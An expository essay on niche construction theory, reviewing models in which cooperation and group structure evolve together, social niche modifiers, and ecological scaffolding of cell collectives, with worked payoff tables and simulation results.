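# Niche construction by collectives that build the environment sustaining their own organization

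## What niche construction is, and when it sustains a collective

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their environment and thereby change the natural selection acting on them or their descendants. The usual example is a beaver dam, which turns part of a stream into a lake, so beavers born there later live beside still water. According to *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016), the dam alters selection on many beaver traits besides dam building, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease.

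Groups make many of the largest structures of this kind. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003), the book that set out the theory at length, describes a single nest of the leaf-cutter ant *Atta sexdens* with about a thousand chambers, from which the ants had carried some 40 tonnes of soil. Such a nest raises a narrower question than the dam does, which is whether a structure that a group builds helps to preserve the group's own organization (the way its members stay together and divide the work). If it does, is the effect only temporary, or does the structure also favour, over generations, the kind of group that builds it? The same questions apply to human institutions and to groups of AI agents that write their own working instructions.

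### Organism and environment

Niche construction theory began as an objection to the classical Darwinian view of evolution. Levins and Lewontin (1983) argue in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* that organism and environment "actively codetermine each other". In classical Darwinism, as they describe it, mutation supplies variants and an environment that follows its own geological and meteorological laws selects among them, so the organism is the passive meeting point of these forces.

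Richard Lewontin, the Harvard biologist behind the argument, wrote the difference as two pairs of equations, which Odling-Smee and colleagues reproduce. Let O stand for the state of the organisms and E for the state of the environment. The classical picture is then:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Organisms change in response to themselves and their surroundings, while the surroundings change without regard to the organisms. One could work out the whole history of the environment first and fit the organisms to it afterwards. Lewontin's own version puts O into the second equation as well:

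dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Now neither history can be worked out without the other. The beaver's lake belongs to E, and it exists because of O.

This feedback matters to evolution only if the change lasts. Often it doesn't, because waste disperses or other creatures eat it. Odling-Smee and colleagues give two ways a change can last long enough. The first is for each generation to repeat it. A spider's web may not survive the day, but the spider builds another, as its ancestors did, so a web is nearly always there to influence selection. Spiders of one African genus, for example, build dummy spiders into their webs, probably to distract birds. The second is for the change to outlive the organism that made it. Many generations of tunnelling and casting have produced the soil around a living earthworm, and it suits the worm so well that earthworms have kept the kidneys of their freshwater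 ancestors.

Odling-Smee named this second route ecological inheritance, in which later generations inherit a changed environment, such as a nest or a soil. For beavers, the changed selection pressures last as long as the dam, lake and lodge do, and Laland (2006) notes that families often maintain a dam for decades.

Ecological inheritance is more like inheriting property than inheriting genes. An animal receives its genes once, from its parents, but it can inherit a changed environment at any point in its life, from any organism that lived there before it, related or not. This can be a problem for groups, because a nest shelters whoever is inside, including those who did not help dig it.

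### Neighbouring ideas

Ecologists already had a similar concept, "ecosystem engineering", which Jones, Lawton and Shachak introduced in 1994 for organisms that modify their physical surroundings and so alter the supply of resources or the flow of energy. *Niche construction in ecology*, an online overview of the field, gives the example of kelp, which grows into forests where countless other species live. Kelp is an ecosystem engineer because its growth creates habitat, but it is a niche constructor only if it also changes the selection on some population. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, distinguishes the two by timescale, with engineering studied over ecological time and niche construction over evolutionary time. Odling-Smee and colleagues, however, treat the terms as essentially equivalent. The distinction matters here because a group can remake its surroundings thoroughly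 without making any trait more or less common.

Organisms can also improve their fit with their environment by moving or by changing themselves. Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues call these niche choice and niche conformance in *How Individualized Niches Arise*. In an example of niche choice, azure sand grasshoppers prefer ground that matches their colour, and those that researchers painted dark preferred dark ground whatever their natural colour. Water fleas show niche conformance when they grow spines and helmets because predators are likely. Neither animal alters its environment. Odling-Smee and colleagues count relocation as niche construction, but Trappes and colleagues reserve the term for changes to the environment. The narrower usage is better for groups that build, because a group that only moves leaves no structure for anyone to inherit.

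Biologists still argue about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or just a product of earlier selection. *The Niche Construction Perspective*, a 2014 exchange between sceptics and one advocate, records a good deal of agreement: biologists using standard theory have always known that organisms change their surroundings, and the theory can in principle explain what follows. The advocate objects that in practice it often fails to produce the explanations. A later paper, *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022), concludes that the answer depends on the context. The dispute matters little to the present question, because whether a particular nest favours nest-builders is a matter of fact on either view.

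### Selection, groups and free riders

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced natural selection to three requirements: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness must be heritable, meaning that parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

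The list doesn't specify the mechanism of inheritance, so a custom that the young learn from the old can evolve by selection just as a gene can. It also doesn't specify what the "individuals" are. In 1970, Lewontin substituted populations for organisms and found that the logic still held, though he added that almost nobody had direct evidence of selection on units other than the organism.

A collective is a group treated as a unit, and its members are the cells, animals, people or agents that make it up. Selection may or may not act on a collective as a single entity. Philosophers of biology call an entity an "interactor" if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, which causes some variants to leave more copies than others. An ant colony is plausibly an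 interactor, but the passengers on a bus are not.

Selection on the members of a collective can favour traits that selection on the whole disfavours. Lewontin gives the case of a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, in which abnormal particles in the cell fluid crowd out the normal ones, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies.

In groups that build, the same conflict is usually a public-goods problem. A public good is a benefit that some members spend energy or other resources to produce and that others can use without contributing. Members that do so are called free riders. Suppose ten animals share a burrow. An animal that digs spends 3 units of energy and adds 10 units' worth of shelter, which all ten share equally, so each gains 1 unit.

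| Who digs | Each digger's net gain | Each idler's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 − 3 = 7 | none idle |
| Nine | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 |
| One | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 |
| Nobody | none dig | 0 |

The single idler among nine diggers ends up with 9, while each digger ends up with 6. The idler would have had 7 if it had dug too. An animal does better by idling however many others dig, because its own digging always takes 3 from it and gives back 1. If the young behave like their parents and animals with a higher net gain leave more young, the share of diggers falls in every mixed burrow, even though a burrow full of diggers does better than any other kind.

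Krakauer, Page and Erwin reached a similar result for niche construction in a 2009 model, which *Niche construction in ecology* summarizes: competition tends to eliminate constructors when what they build is a shared resource. Diggers may persist if they share burrows with other diggers more often than chance would predict, which biologists call assortment, or if they carry traits that change the payoffs, known as social niche modifiers. Some such mechanism is needed, because a burrow's usefulness to the group does not by itself explain why animals still dig.

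### Four conditions

A collective builds an environment that keeps selecting for its own organization when four things are true:

1. Members of the collective build a structure.
2. The structure lasts, either because it is durable or because members keep renewing it.
3. It changes which traits are kept, whether they pass on by genes, by learning or by copying.
4. The traits kept include those that build the structure and hold the collective together.

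No author in this literature states the four conditions as a set, although most of their parts are borrowed. Matthews and colleagues proposed three criteria in 2014. In the simplified form given by Laland and colleagues, an organism must significantly modify its environment, the modification must influence selection on some recipient, and at least one recipient population must evolve in response. Condition 1 is the first criterion with "members" in place of "an organism", and condition 3 combines the other two. Condition 2 is the requirement of persistence from Odling-Smee and colleagues. The wording about genes, learning and copying leaves the mechanism of inheritance open, as Lewontin does.

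Condition 4 is what this account adds to niche construction theory, which deliberately omits it because the recipient may be any trait of the builder or another species altogether. In *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon*, Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical model of two species that each change the conditions of selection by building up the other's niche while running down their own resources. Depending on where they start, the two species either coexist in repeating cycles or both die out. The closest precedent for condition 4 is Richard Dawkins's extended phenotype, in which selection feeds back on the same genes that are responsible for the building. Condition 4 also requires that the traits that hold the group together benefit, but it allows the building to be learned.

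Condition 4 can be met in a weak way. Laland and colleagues discuss models in which a building trait spreads although it brings no advantage of its own. The construction causes selection on a second trait, and the building trait spreads along with that trait because the two are statistically associated. Building then becomes common, as condition 4 requires, but if the association breaks, nothing keeps it common.

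For many familiar structures, the evidence is far from establishing condition 4. Laland and colleagues, who advocate the theory, concede that for many nests and burrows nobody has yet demonstrated any feedback on the builder's evolution. They do cite some good cases. For example, yeast alters the fruit it grows on in a way that attracts fruit flies, and the flies help it spread.

### Maintaining an organization and selecting for it

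Writers on nests, mounds and institutions often conflate two claims. The first is that the structure maintains the collective's organization now, and that without it the group would scatter, starve or stop dividing its work. The second is that the structure selects for that organization over generations, so that members and groups that build become or remain common. The second claim needs different evidence and can be false even when the first is true.

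Suppose nine of the ten animals in the burrow dig and one idles. The burrow keeps all ten alive and together this season, but the idler has the most resources left for offspring. So the burrow maintains the group, while selection within the group works against digging.

An oil rig is a real but extreme example of a structure that sustains a community that did not build it. *Niche construction in ecology* describes the organisms that attach to such submerged structures and the local food web that could not exist without them. The steel holds that community in place, but nothing about living there makes rig-building more common.

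Soil crusts in the Negev desert are a harder, intermediate case. Communities of algae, cyanobacteria and fungi there secrete sugars that bind the sand into a crust. Odling-Smee and colleagues report that the crust protects the colonies from heat and reduces the soil's uptake of rainwater by about 30 per cent. The members therefore build the crust and benefit from it. But a cell that secretes nothing gets the same protection from heat, so whether the crust sustains the collective remains an open question until somebody compares how well secretors and non-secretors do under it.

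Construction can also meet the first three conditions and still harm the builders. Bacteria in a closed flask release acids that slow their own growth. As the acid accumulates, it favours cells that tolerate it, whether or not they produce it. Something comparable happened on a planetary scale with oxygen, which began as a by-product of photosynthesis and over billions of years came to make up 21 per cent of the atmosphere. Odling-Smee and colleagues list superoxide dismutase, an enzyme that protects cells against oxidation, among the adaptations that probably followed. Trappes and colleagues accordingly define niche construction so that it can either raise or lower the builder's fitness.

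The most direct way to check the first claim is to remove the structure and observe whether the collective's organization persists, collapses for good, or comes back as the members rebuild. The structure was not maintaining the organization if it persists, and probably was if it collapses. But removal does other damage too, as when digging up a nest injures ants as well as exposing them. Adding a substitute helps to separate these effects because it supplies the structure without its builders. Ecologists have done this by laying out artificial mussel mats and by tying leaves together as caterpillars do.

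Rebuilding is the most informative outcome because it shows that the members still have the traits needed to build, but it does not show that the structure keeps those traits common. Testing that requires an experiment that runs over generations, in which some groups keep their structure, others lose it every generation, and the builders are counted at the end.

A horned beetle mother packs a ball of dung around each egg, and the larva feeds on it. Snell-Rood and colleagues, whose work Laland and colleagues introduce, tested whether this provision normally shields the young from the effects of harmful mutations by examining young reared in conditions that mimic its loss. Their provisional data partly supported this, with results that varied from one mutation to another. The finding bears on condition 3, because a mutation that does no harm inside the ball may be harmful outside it. Testing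 whether the ball also favours mothers who make good ones would require following the mothers' traits as well as the larvae's.

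## Models in which cooperation and group structure evolve together

Diggers can compete successfully with idlers if they mostly share burrows with other diggers, but something has to bring the diggers together. Powers, Penn and Watson (2011), in *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, point out that nearly all models of cooperation leave this unexplained. The modeller fixes a population structure, such as the size of groups or the distance offspring travel, and works out how much cooperation evolves in it. This explains why cooperation suits the organisms' social environment, but not why they live in that environment rather than in one where cheats do better.

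Organisms often have some influence over the structure of their groups. Some mammals turn newcomers away once their group exceeds a certain size, and at least one colonial bird species has a partly heritable preference for how many neighbours it nests with. Powers and colleagues therefore model group structure and behaviour as evolving together.

Suppose one inherited trait leads its bearers to live in small groups, an alternative trait leads its bearers to live in large ones, and cooperators do better in small groups. Cooperators will then become more common among bearers of the small-group trait than among everyone else. Geneticists call this statistical association linkage disequilibrium. Because cooperation raises the average fitness of group members, bearers of the small-group trait leave more offspring, and the trait spreads even if small groups have no other advantage.

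Powers (2010) argues in *Social Niche Construction*, the doctoral thesis behind the model, that a mostly selfish population should not be expected to evolve larger groups, even though selfish individuals profit from large mixed groups. The association between selfishness and a preference for large groups works against selfish individuals, because they increasingly meet others like themselves and find few cooperators to exploit.

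### A simulation of group size

The simulation follows 1,000 asexual individuals with two inherited traits. One determines whether an individual cooperates by producing a public good. The other is a preferred founding size, a whole number from 1 to 40, which is how many individuals it "wants" to start a group with. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Individuals form groups with others whose preferred size is the same or close to it. Among those with the same preference, cooperators and selfish individuals mix at random.
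2. The groups grow for five generations. How fast a member reproduces depends on its own behaviour and on the share of cooperators around it.
3. All groups break up into a common pool, to which faster-growing groups contribute more individuals.
4. One per cent of the pool mutates. Nine times in ten, the mutation moves the preferred size up or down by one. Otherwise it turns a cooperator selfish or the reverse.

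Powers and colleagues ran their model for 6,000 cycles and repeated the run 100 times. They used two versions of the payoffs. A cooperator gives itself and its partner a benefit *b* at a cost of 1, and two cooperators split the cost.

| | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 each | 0.6 each |
| Only one cooperates | −0.1 for the cooperator, 0.9 for the other | 0.1 for the cooperator, 1.1 for the other |
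| Neither cooperates | 0 each | 0 each |

When *b* is 0.9, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a selfish player does better whatever the partner does. When *b* is 1.1, it is a Snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Cooperators in a Snowdrift game therefore do well when they are rare, and selection within a group maintains both types.

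Every run began with a preferred group size of 20. When the size was held there, cooperation settled at 0 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 17 per cent in the Snowdrift game, so the researchers used these as the starting levels. Once they let the size evolve, it fell to about 1 in both games and nearly everyone cooperated. Everyone in a group with a single founder descends from that founder, so apart from mutants, a cooperator's benefits go only to other cooperators.

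This result came about differently in the two games. In the Snowdrift game, the preferred size fell from the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rose and fell until mutation happened to produce a preference of 5 or less, which then took over quickly. Runs with a fixed founding size show why. Reducing the size by one always increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game, even from 20 to 19, but made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above a size of 6.

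Selection between groups can act only if groups differ. When founders come together at random, the variance between groups in their share of cooperators is *P*(1 − *P*)/*z*, where *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population and *z* is the number of founders per group. With 20 founders, the variance is about 0.007 if a sixth of the population cooperates, but about 0.00005 if only one individual in a thousand does, as can happen when selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma has nearly eliminated cooperators.

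Two further experiments are more informative than the main result. In one, individuals still formed groups by preferred size, but the simulation drew each group's share of cooperators from the whole population. This broke the association between small groups and cooperation, so the individuals who created better conditions for cooperators no longer kept the benefit. The preferred size did not evolve significantly and cooperation did not increase, although cooperators still did better in small groups.

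Preferred group size therefore meets the fourth condition only in the weak sense, by spreading along with cooperation. But small groups keep renewing the association between the two traits, because they make cooperators more common among individuals who prefer small groups. This makes the association more durable than an accidental one. It is also easier to maintain in the simulation because reproduction is asexual, whereas sexual reproduction would tend to reshuffle the traits and weaken the association.

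In the other experiment, larger groups had an advantage independent of cooperation, such as better defence against predators. This advantage alone would have favoured founding sizes of 20 or more. Groups still became smaller and more cooperative in the Snowdrift game, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because random changes in founding size could no longer bring the population to the sizes at which selection favours cooperation.

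Powers and colleagues say that their numbers illustrate an argument and do not predict quantities in nature. They propose a test on bacteria that secrete siderophores, molecules that gather scarce iron for any cell nearby. An experimenter would supply plenty of iron, so that the bacteria no longer need this public good, and follow them through many rounds of dispersal. The clumps that break off to found new colonies should get larger, then shrink again when iron is scarce. A delayed response would suggest evolution, because cells adjusting directly to iron should change back quickly. The test is similar to removing a structure to see how the collective responds, but here the experimenter removes the benefit of cooperating and observes how the structure changes.

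### Social niches and what modifies them

Group size is only one trait that can affect how much individuals gain by cooperating. Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, generalize the argument with three terms. A social trait is one that affects the fitness of others as well as the actor, such as producing or withholding a public good. The social niche is the setting that determines how selection acts on that trait, or in game theory terms, the game the individuals are effectively playing once everything relevant is taken into account. A social niche modifier is a trait that changes this game for its bearers.

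Ryan and colleagues give examples of modifiers from very different organisms. Most animals begin life as a single cell, which makes the body's cells nearly identical genetically. Worker insects in some societies police one another, so a worker best passes on her genes by helping the queen reproduce. Some fungi live inside grasses and disperse only with their host, so neither partner can reproduce at the other's expense. By contrast, Ryan and colleagues identify no modifier in red grouse competing for food. A bird that ate less would be in the same position as a lone digger, so restraint does not evolve.

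Social niche construction is then a circular process in which a modifier makes cooperation more beneficial among its bearers, so cooperation becomes more common among them. Cooperation raises their fitness, so the modifier spreads, and a stronger version of it can then repeat the process. The modifier must change the interaction specifically for its bearers, because if it improved conditions equally for the entire population, those without it would gain just as much.

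Two species of sea anemone may show the process in nature. *Anthopleura sola* lives alone, and its offspring disperse, so neighbours on the rock are rarely close relatives. Smaller animals convert food into flesh more efficiently, so the shore could support a greater total weight of anemones if each limited its growth, but an individual that did so would lose space to its neighbours. *Anthopleura elegantissima*, descended from the same solitary ancestor, divides without dispersing and forms colonies of clones. Members of a colony share resources and fight other colonies rather than one another. Ryan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a change in the tendency to disperse altered the social niche. Cloning has appeared and disappeared several times in this group of anemones, and the comparison cannot establish that the benefits of cooperation drove the change.

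### How assortment changes the game

The effect of assortment is easy to calculate. In a game between two players, let R be what each gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the other gets T. Four games follow from how these payoffs compare:

| | S is less than P | S is greater than P |
|---|---|---|
| T is greater than R | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
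| T is less than R | Stag Hunt | Harmony Game |

In the Stag Hunt, cooperation pays if enough others cooperate. In the Harmony Game it always pays.

Now suppose that an individual meets someone with its own social trait with probability *a*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's payoff against a random partner who is selfish was S, but with probability *a* it now gets R instead. A selfish individual that would have got T from a cooperator gets P instead with the same probability. The effective payoffs are therefore:

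S becomes S + *a*(R − S)

T becomes T + *a*(P − T)

R and P stay the same. With R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Assortment *a* | Effective S | Effective T | Effective game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | boundary |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Harmony Game |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Harmony Game |

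At *a* = 1/3, S equals P and T equals R, so cooperating and not cooperating give the same payoff. Above 1/3, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the rest of the population does.

The biologist William Hamilton derived the same threshold differently in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. Here a lone cooperator loses *c* = 0.5 and its partner gains *b* = 1.5. Two cooperators each get 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is R. Selection therefore favours helping when *r* exceeds 0.5/1.5, or one third. Relatedness corresponds to *a* because relatives are more likely than strangers to share a trait.

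The match is exact because each act of help has the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does. In the simulation, two cooperators split the cost, so the match is not exact. Rescaling the *b* = 0.9 payoffs to make R equal 1 gives S = −0.25 and T = 2.25. As assortment increases, S passes P at *a* = 0.2, but T does not fall below R until *a* is about 0.56. Between those values the effective game is Snowdrift. In a group descended from *z* founders, two members share a founder roughly 1/*z* of the time, so an assortment of 0.2 corresponds to about five founders. The simulated populations also began to favour small groups at about that size.

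Punishment, another modifier, lowers the payoff for cheating a cooperator (T), because the cheat no longer keeps all it gains, but it does not change the payoff for cooperating with a cheat (S). Punishment alone can therefore turn this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt but not into a Harmony Game, so cooperation would still spread only once cooperators were common enough.

More assortment can make a group worse off. In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.8 and T = 1.8, two cooperators earn an average of 1 each, while a cooperator and a defector earn an average of 1.3. Ryan and colleagues note that in such games the group does best when its members divide the work, so pairing like with like can be harmful. This limits the theory as an explanation of how collectives are organized, since it accounts more readily for members staying together than for their doing different jobs.

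### How the process begins

In the worked example, raising assortment from 0 to 0.05 changes S from −0.5 to −0.425 and T from 1.5 to 1.425, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperators still die out. The individuals who caused the increase therefore gain nothing by it. This is a serious difficulty, because natural selection cannot favour the trait for a benefit that would appear only after several more such steps had made cooperation advantageous.

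Powers and colleagues answer that the process may start in a different game, the Snowdrift game, where some cooperators are always present and a small increase in assortment brings an immediate benefit. Experiments on yeast found in 2009 that secreting an enzyme to digest sugar outside the cell is a Snowdrift interaction, and cheats among some social spiders do well only while they are scarce. Once a Snowdrift interaction has produced small groups of close relatives, those groups could also support kinds of cooperation that reduce the cooperator's own fitness more. The simulation supports the evolution of small groups in a Snowdrift game well, since the result held even when larger groups had an advantage. The later spread of other kinds of cooperation is a conjecture that Powers and colleagues leave for future research.

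In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, the simulation relied on chance for cooperation to arise. It did arise from a founding size of 20 with nothing favouring larger groups, but Powers and colleagues concede that it might never do so from a much larger founding size.

Multicellular life suggests another way that cooperation and group structure could begin to evolve together. If cells normally separate after dividing, a mutation that makes daughter cells slightly more likely to stick together hardly changes average assortment. But the cells that do stick are next to their own clones, so assortment among them is nearly complete. Ryan and colleagues argue that selection could then gradually increase stickiness.

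In the worked example, a rare mutant that cooperates and sticks to its clone with probability *q* gains 1 when it sticks and loses 0.5 when it drifts off among unrelated, selfish cells. Its average payoff is 1.5*q* − 0.5, which is positive only if *q* exceeds one third, the same threshold as before. Gradual change therefore works only if free cells avoid the loss, for instance because cells produce the public good only in clumps. Then even a mutant that sticks one time in ten has a positive average payoff of 0.1.

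In *Metagames*, a later thesis from the same university, Jackson (2016) studies the difficulty by letting traits that change the game evolve along with behaviour in the game. He finds that assortment on the social trait alone lets game-changing traits evolve only where selection already favours cooperation. In one set of calculations, half the population cooperates and half carries a trait for greater assortment. With R = 1 and P = 0, that trait spreads only if S > T − 1, which is also the condition for cooperators to earn more than selfish individuals. In the worked example, cooperators earn an average of 0.25 and selfish individuals 0.75, so the trait does not spread.

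According to Jackson, the missing element is assortment on the game-changing trait itself. Individuals who promote cooperation have to meet others who promote it, or the benefits go partly to those who don't. He adds that earlier accounts included this second kind of assortment implicitly. The group-size simulation, for example, sorts individuals by preferred size before forming groups. Powers acknowledges this and argues that a preference for a kind of group means little unless individuals with that preference tend to end up in such groups. This defence is reasonable for group size, where similar preferences naturally bring individuals together, but an animal that punishes cheats has no obvious reason to live among other punishers.

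Some populations may avoid this difficulty. Accounts of ecological scaffolding propose that a patchy environment can divide a population into its first groups. Human groups can also discuss a change to their rules before making it, as Powers and Lehmann (2013) model in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* presents a related framework, in which a few long-lived agents choose which game to play next rather than being replaced through selection.

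### From selection on members to selection on collectives

In the models described so far, selection acts on members, even though their traits concern groups. Ryan and colleagues argue that this can still produce collectives that selection acts on directly, as it does on animals made of cells.

Their reasoning uses a version of Lewontin's requirements, derived from the work of the population geneticist George Price, in which an entity's characteristics must correlate with its fitness and with its offspring's characteristics. Free-living cells meet both requirements, but loose groups of cells meet neither, because their characteristics have little consistent effect on their fitness and competition among their members changes the group's composition before the group can pass it on.

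As a modifier aligns the members' interests, fitness differences shrink within groups and grow between them. The variance in cooperation across the population is *P*(1 − *P*), and the part between groups newly founded by *z* individuals is *P*(1 − *P*)/*z*. The share of the variance that lies between groups is therefore a twentieth with 20 founders, a fifth with five, and all of it with one.

Groups with fewer founders also have clearer parentage. When 20 founders are drawn from a common pool, they may come from 20 earlier groups, and the new group resembles none of them closely. A single founder comes from one group and carries that group's type forward, so the new group has something like a parent.

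Ryan and colleagues argue that members gain individually from aligning their interests with those of their neighbours, and that selection on collectives arises as a side effect. *Explaining cooperative groups via social niche construction*, a short conference paper, describes members as becoming "locked in" to their group in this way. The more familiar explanation is that groups with less internal conflict outcompeted groups with more. Ryan and colleagues object that this is circular, because groups could hardly evolve adaptations by competing before selection could act on them as groups.

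Selection between groups is present in the simulation from the first cycle, however, because fast-growing groups contribute more individuals to the pool. Powers and colleagues accept that one can describe the results equally well as selection among relatives or as selection among groups. Ryan and colleagues distinguish groups that merely differ in success from groups that also pass on their characteristics. Their account explains how groups of the first kind can turn into groups of the second, but it explains less about where competition between groups came from.

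Even then the change may be incomplete, because selfish mutants can still arise as a group grows from a single cell, as cancer does in animals.

### Whether this needs a new evolutionary cause

A sceptic may accept all of this but deny that it adds anything to standard evolutionary theory. The evolutionary biologist George Williams stated the standard position in 1992: "Adaptation is always asymmetrical; organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa." A dam may suit a beaver, but the stream did not evolve to suit it. The sceptics in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, a 2014 exchange by Scott-Phillips and colleagues, reserve the term "evolutionary process" for what changes gene frequencies directly, such as selection or mutation. They count niche construction among the many things that determine what selection favours.

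The simulation gives this view considerable support. It contains mutation, reproduction, chance and a statistical association between two traits, all of which population geneticists have studied for decades. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers built similar models for mating systems and dispersal. No environment in the simulation adapts to an organism in Williams's sense, because preferred group size is a trait of the organisms.

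Ryan and colleagues reply that the standard approach explains cooperation by something outside the organism that it leaves unexplained. If relatives cooperate because they live together, we still need to know why they live together. Cooperation may have made living together worthwhile, in which case each trait partly explains the other. The advocate in the 2014 exchange likewise wants to count anything that systematically steers selection as an evolutionary process, even if it doesn't change gene frequencies by itself.

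Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "process", which the simulation cannot settle. It does show that the choice of what to hold fixed can greatly change the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with founding size fixed at 20, cooperation settles at zero, but if the size can evolve, nearly everyone ends up cooperating. Ordinary population genetics would give a biologist the right answer, provided they let group size evolve instead of treating it as part of the landscape.

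Ryan and colleagues also make a bolder, falsifiable prediction that wherever biologists find cooperation, they will find mechanisms that support it and evolved together with it. Finding a mechanism that supports cooperation isn't enough to confirm this, because the mechanism may have evolved for another reason. Some cooperation may also need no evolved mechanism. Powers himself observes that when food grows in patches, the animals that eat it end up in groups whether or not they have a trait for grouping.

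## From conditions imposed from outside to conditions the collective makes

Patchy food can bring organisms together. It can also make groups of cells evolve somewhat as organisms do, even if the cells have no trait for living in groups, as Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020) show with a mathematical model in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*. They call such an environment an ecological scaffold because it lets collectives vary, reproduce and pass on traits before they can do so on their own.

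The model addresses the kind of circularity that Ryan and colleagues objected to, since selection among collectives cannot explain how collectives first came to reproduce. Black and colleagues look for an explanation in the surroundings, whereas Ryan and colleagues looked for one in the members' individual gains.

### Cells on patches

Food in the model comes in separate patches, and each cycle has three steps:

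1. A single cell lands on each patch.
2. The cell and its descendants divide and use up the food, while mutations make some of them grow faster or slower. Once the food has gone, they start to die. No cell can leave.
3. After a fixed time, an outside event such as a tide or a gust of wind disperses the cells. Survivors picked at random from all the patches each found a new patch.

Through these steps, the patches meet Lewontin's requirements. Patches vary because their cells cannot mix, patches with more survivors start more new patches, and a new patch resembles its parent because a single cell from the parent started it. The cells have no adaptation that causes this.

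Growth rate is the trait that evolves, and whether it increases or decreases depends on when cells disperse. Suppose a patch can feed 1,024 cells. Fast cells double every hour and slow cells every two hours, and once the food runs out, half the cells die each hour.

| Time of dispersal | Survivors if a fast cell founded the patch | Survivors if a slow cell founded it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 256 | 16 |
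| 20 hours | 1 | 1,024 |

Late dispersal favours slow growth only because each patch has one founder. If one cell of each type landed on the same patch, the fast cells would outnumber the slow ones by about 30 to 1 when the food ran out, and would keep that lead as both types starved.

Black and colleagues started their simulated cells at a growth rate of 1.8. At that rate, the number of cells on a patch peaks at about time 16.5. When dispersal happened at time 10, the growth rate rose to 2, the highest the model allows. When it happened at time 30, the growth rate fell and patches had more living cells left to disperse, although faster cells still outcompeted slower ones within each patch.

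The model can also produce a division of labour, which social niche construction explains less easily. In an extended version, a dividing cell sometimes produces a helper that eats but can neither divide nor disperse. Helpers disappeared when they contributed nothing. When they helped other cells disperse and dispersal came late, the chance that a division would produce a helper settled at about 15 per cent. When dispersal came early, selection favoured helpers only if cells grew fast enough to exhaust their food before dispersal.

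Slower growth depends on the patch regime. If cells can move at any time, a fast-growing cell's descendants can leave before exhausting their patch and reach new patches first. In that case, Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, expects fast growers to take over quickly and perhaps destroy the whole population by overusing every patch. Altruism also depended on specific conditions in a separate model of microbes, presented in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism in microbial populations*. Altruists took over only when nutrients were very scarce and cells also dispersed between groups, and a sharp rise in nutrients could let selfish mutants displace them.

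The patches, like an oil rig, sustain collectives that did not build them, but unlike the rig, they also change which traits succeed. They therefore meet the third condition for a self-sustaining environment but not the first. When the patches disappear, the cells cannot replace them.

### Making the trait outlast the scaffold

Living organisms seldom depend on an outside barrier to keep their cells together. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) use "endogenization" for the process by which collectives evolve properties that let them persist without their scaffold. One such property is the ability to secrete a matrix, a material that surrounds the cells and holds them together.

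Bourrat's 2022 model does this through a trade-off between growth and dispersal. Cells live on a grid of 200 patches, and a single gene determines both how fast a cell grows, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how likely it is to stay in its patch. Fast-growing cells often move to neighbouring patches, while slow-growing cells tend to stay and are hard for outsiders to displace once they fill a patch. A glue could have all these effects, since making it would slow a cell's growth, and the glue would hold cells in place and perhaps keep outsiders from invading.

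Every *T* generations, a patch can also send out one cell to found a new group if that cell's growth rate is below 0.5. All the cells on a patch die if their number exceeds a maximum, *S*, or when the food spoils after 30 generations. The empty patch then refills with food.

Bourrat tried 72 combinations of *T* (3 to 10) and *S* (4 to 20) under three regimes, each for 30,000 cell generations.

| Regime | When cells can move between patches | Final growth rate |
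|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | At any time | Close to 2 in every combination |
| Scaffold | Only every *T* generations | Below 0.3 in most combinations |
| Scaffold removed | Every *T* generations for the first 1,500, then at any time | Below 0.5 if *T* and *S* are fairly small, otherwise rises again |

Even with the scaffold in place, the population died out before the end of the run when *T* was above 8 and *S* below 10, because groups outgrew their food before they could send out a founder.

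The first and third regimes have the same rules for most of the run, but they can end in opposite states. In the third, the cells are already growing slowly when the barrier disappears. A mutation changes a cell's growth rate by only 1 per cent of the maximum, so a faster-growing mutant is still too sticky to spread well by itself, but it makes its patch more likely to run out of food. Staying in a group and sending out a founder leaves more descendants in the long run. This advantage is lost when *T* is large, because groups send out founders too rarely, or when *S* is large, because overuse does too little harm.

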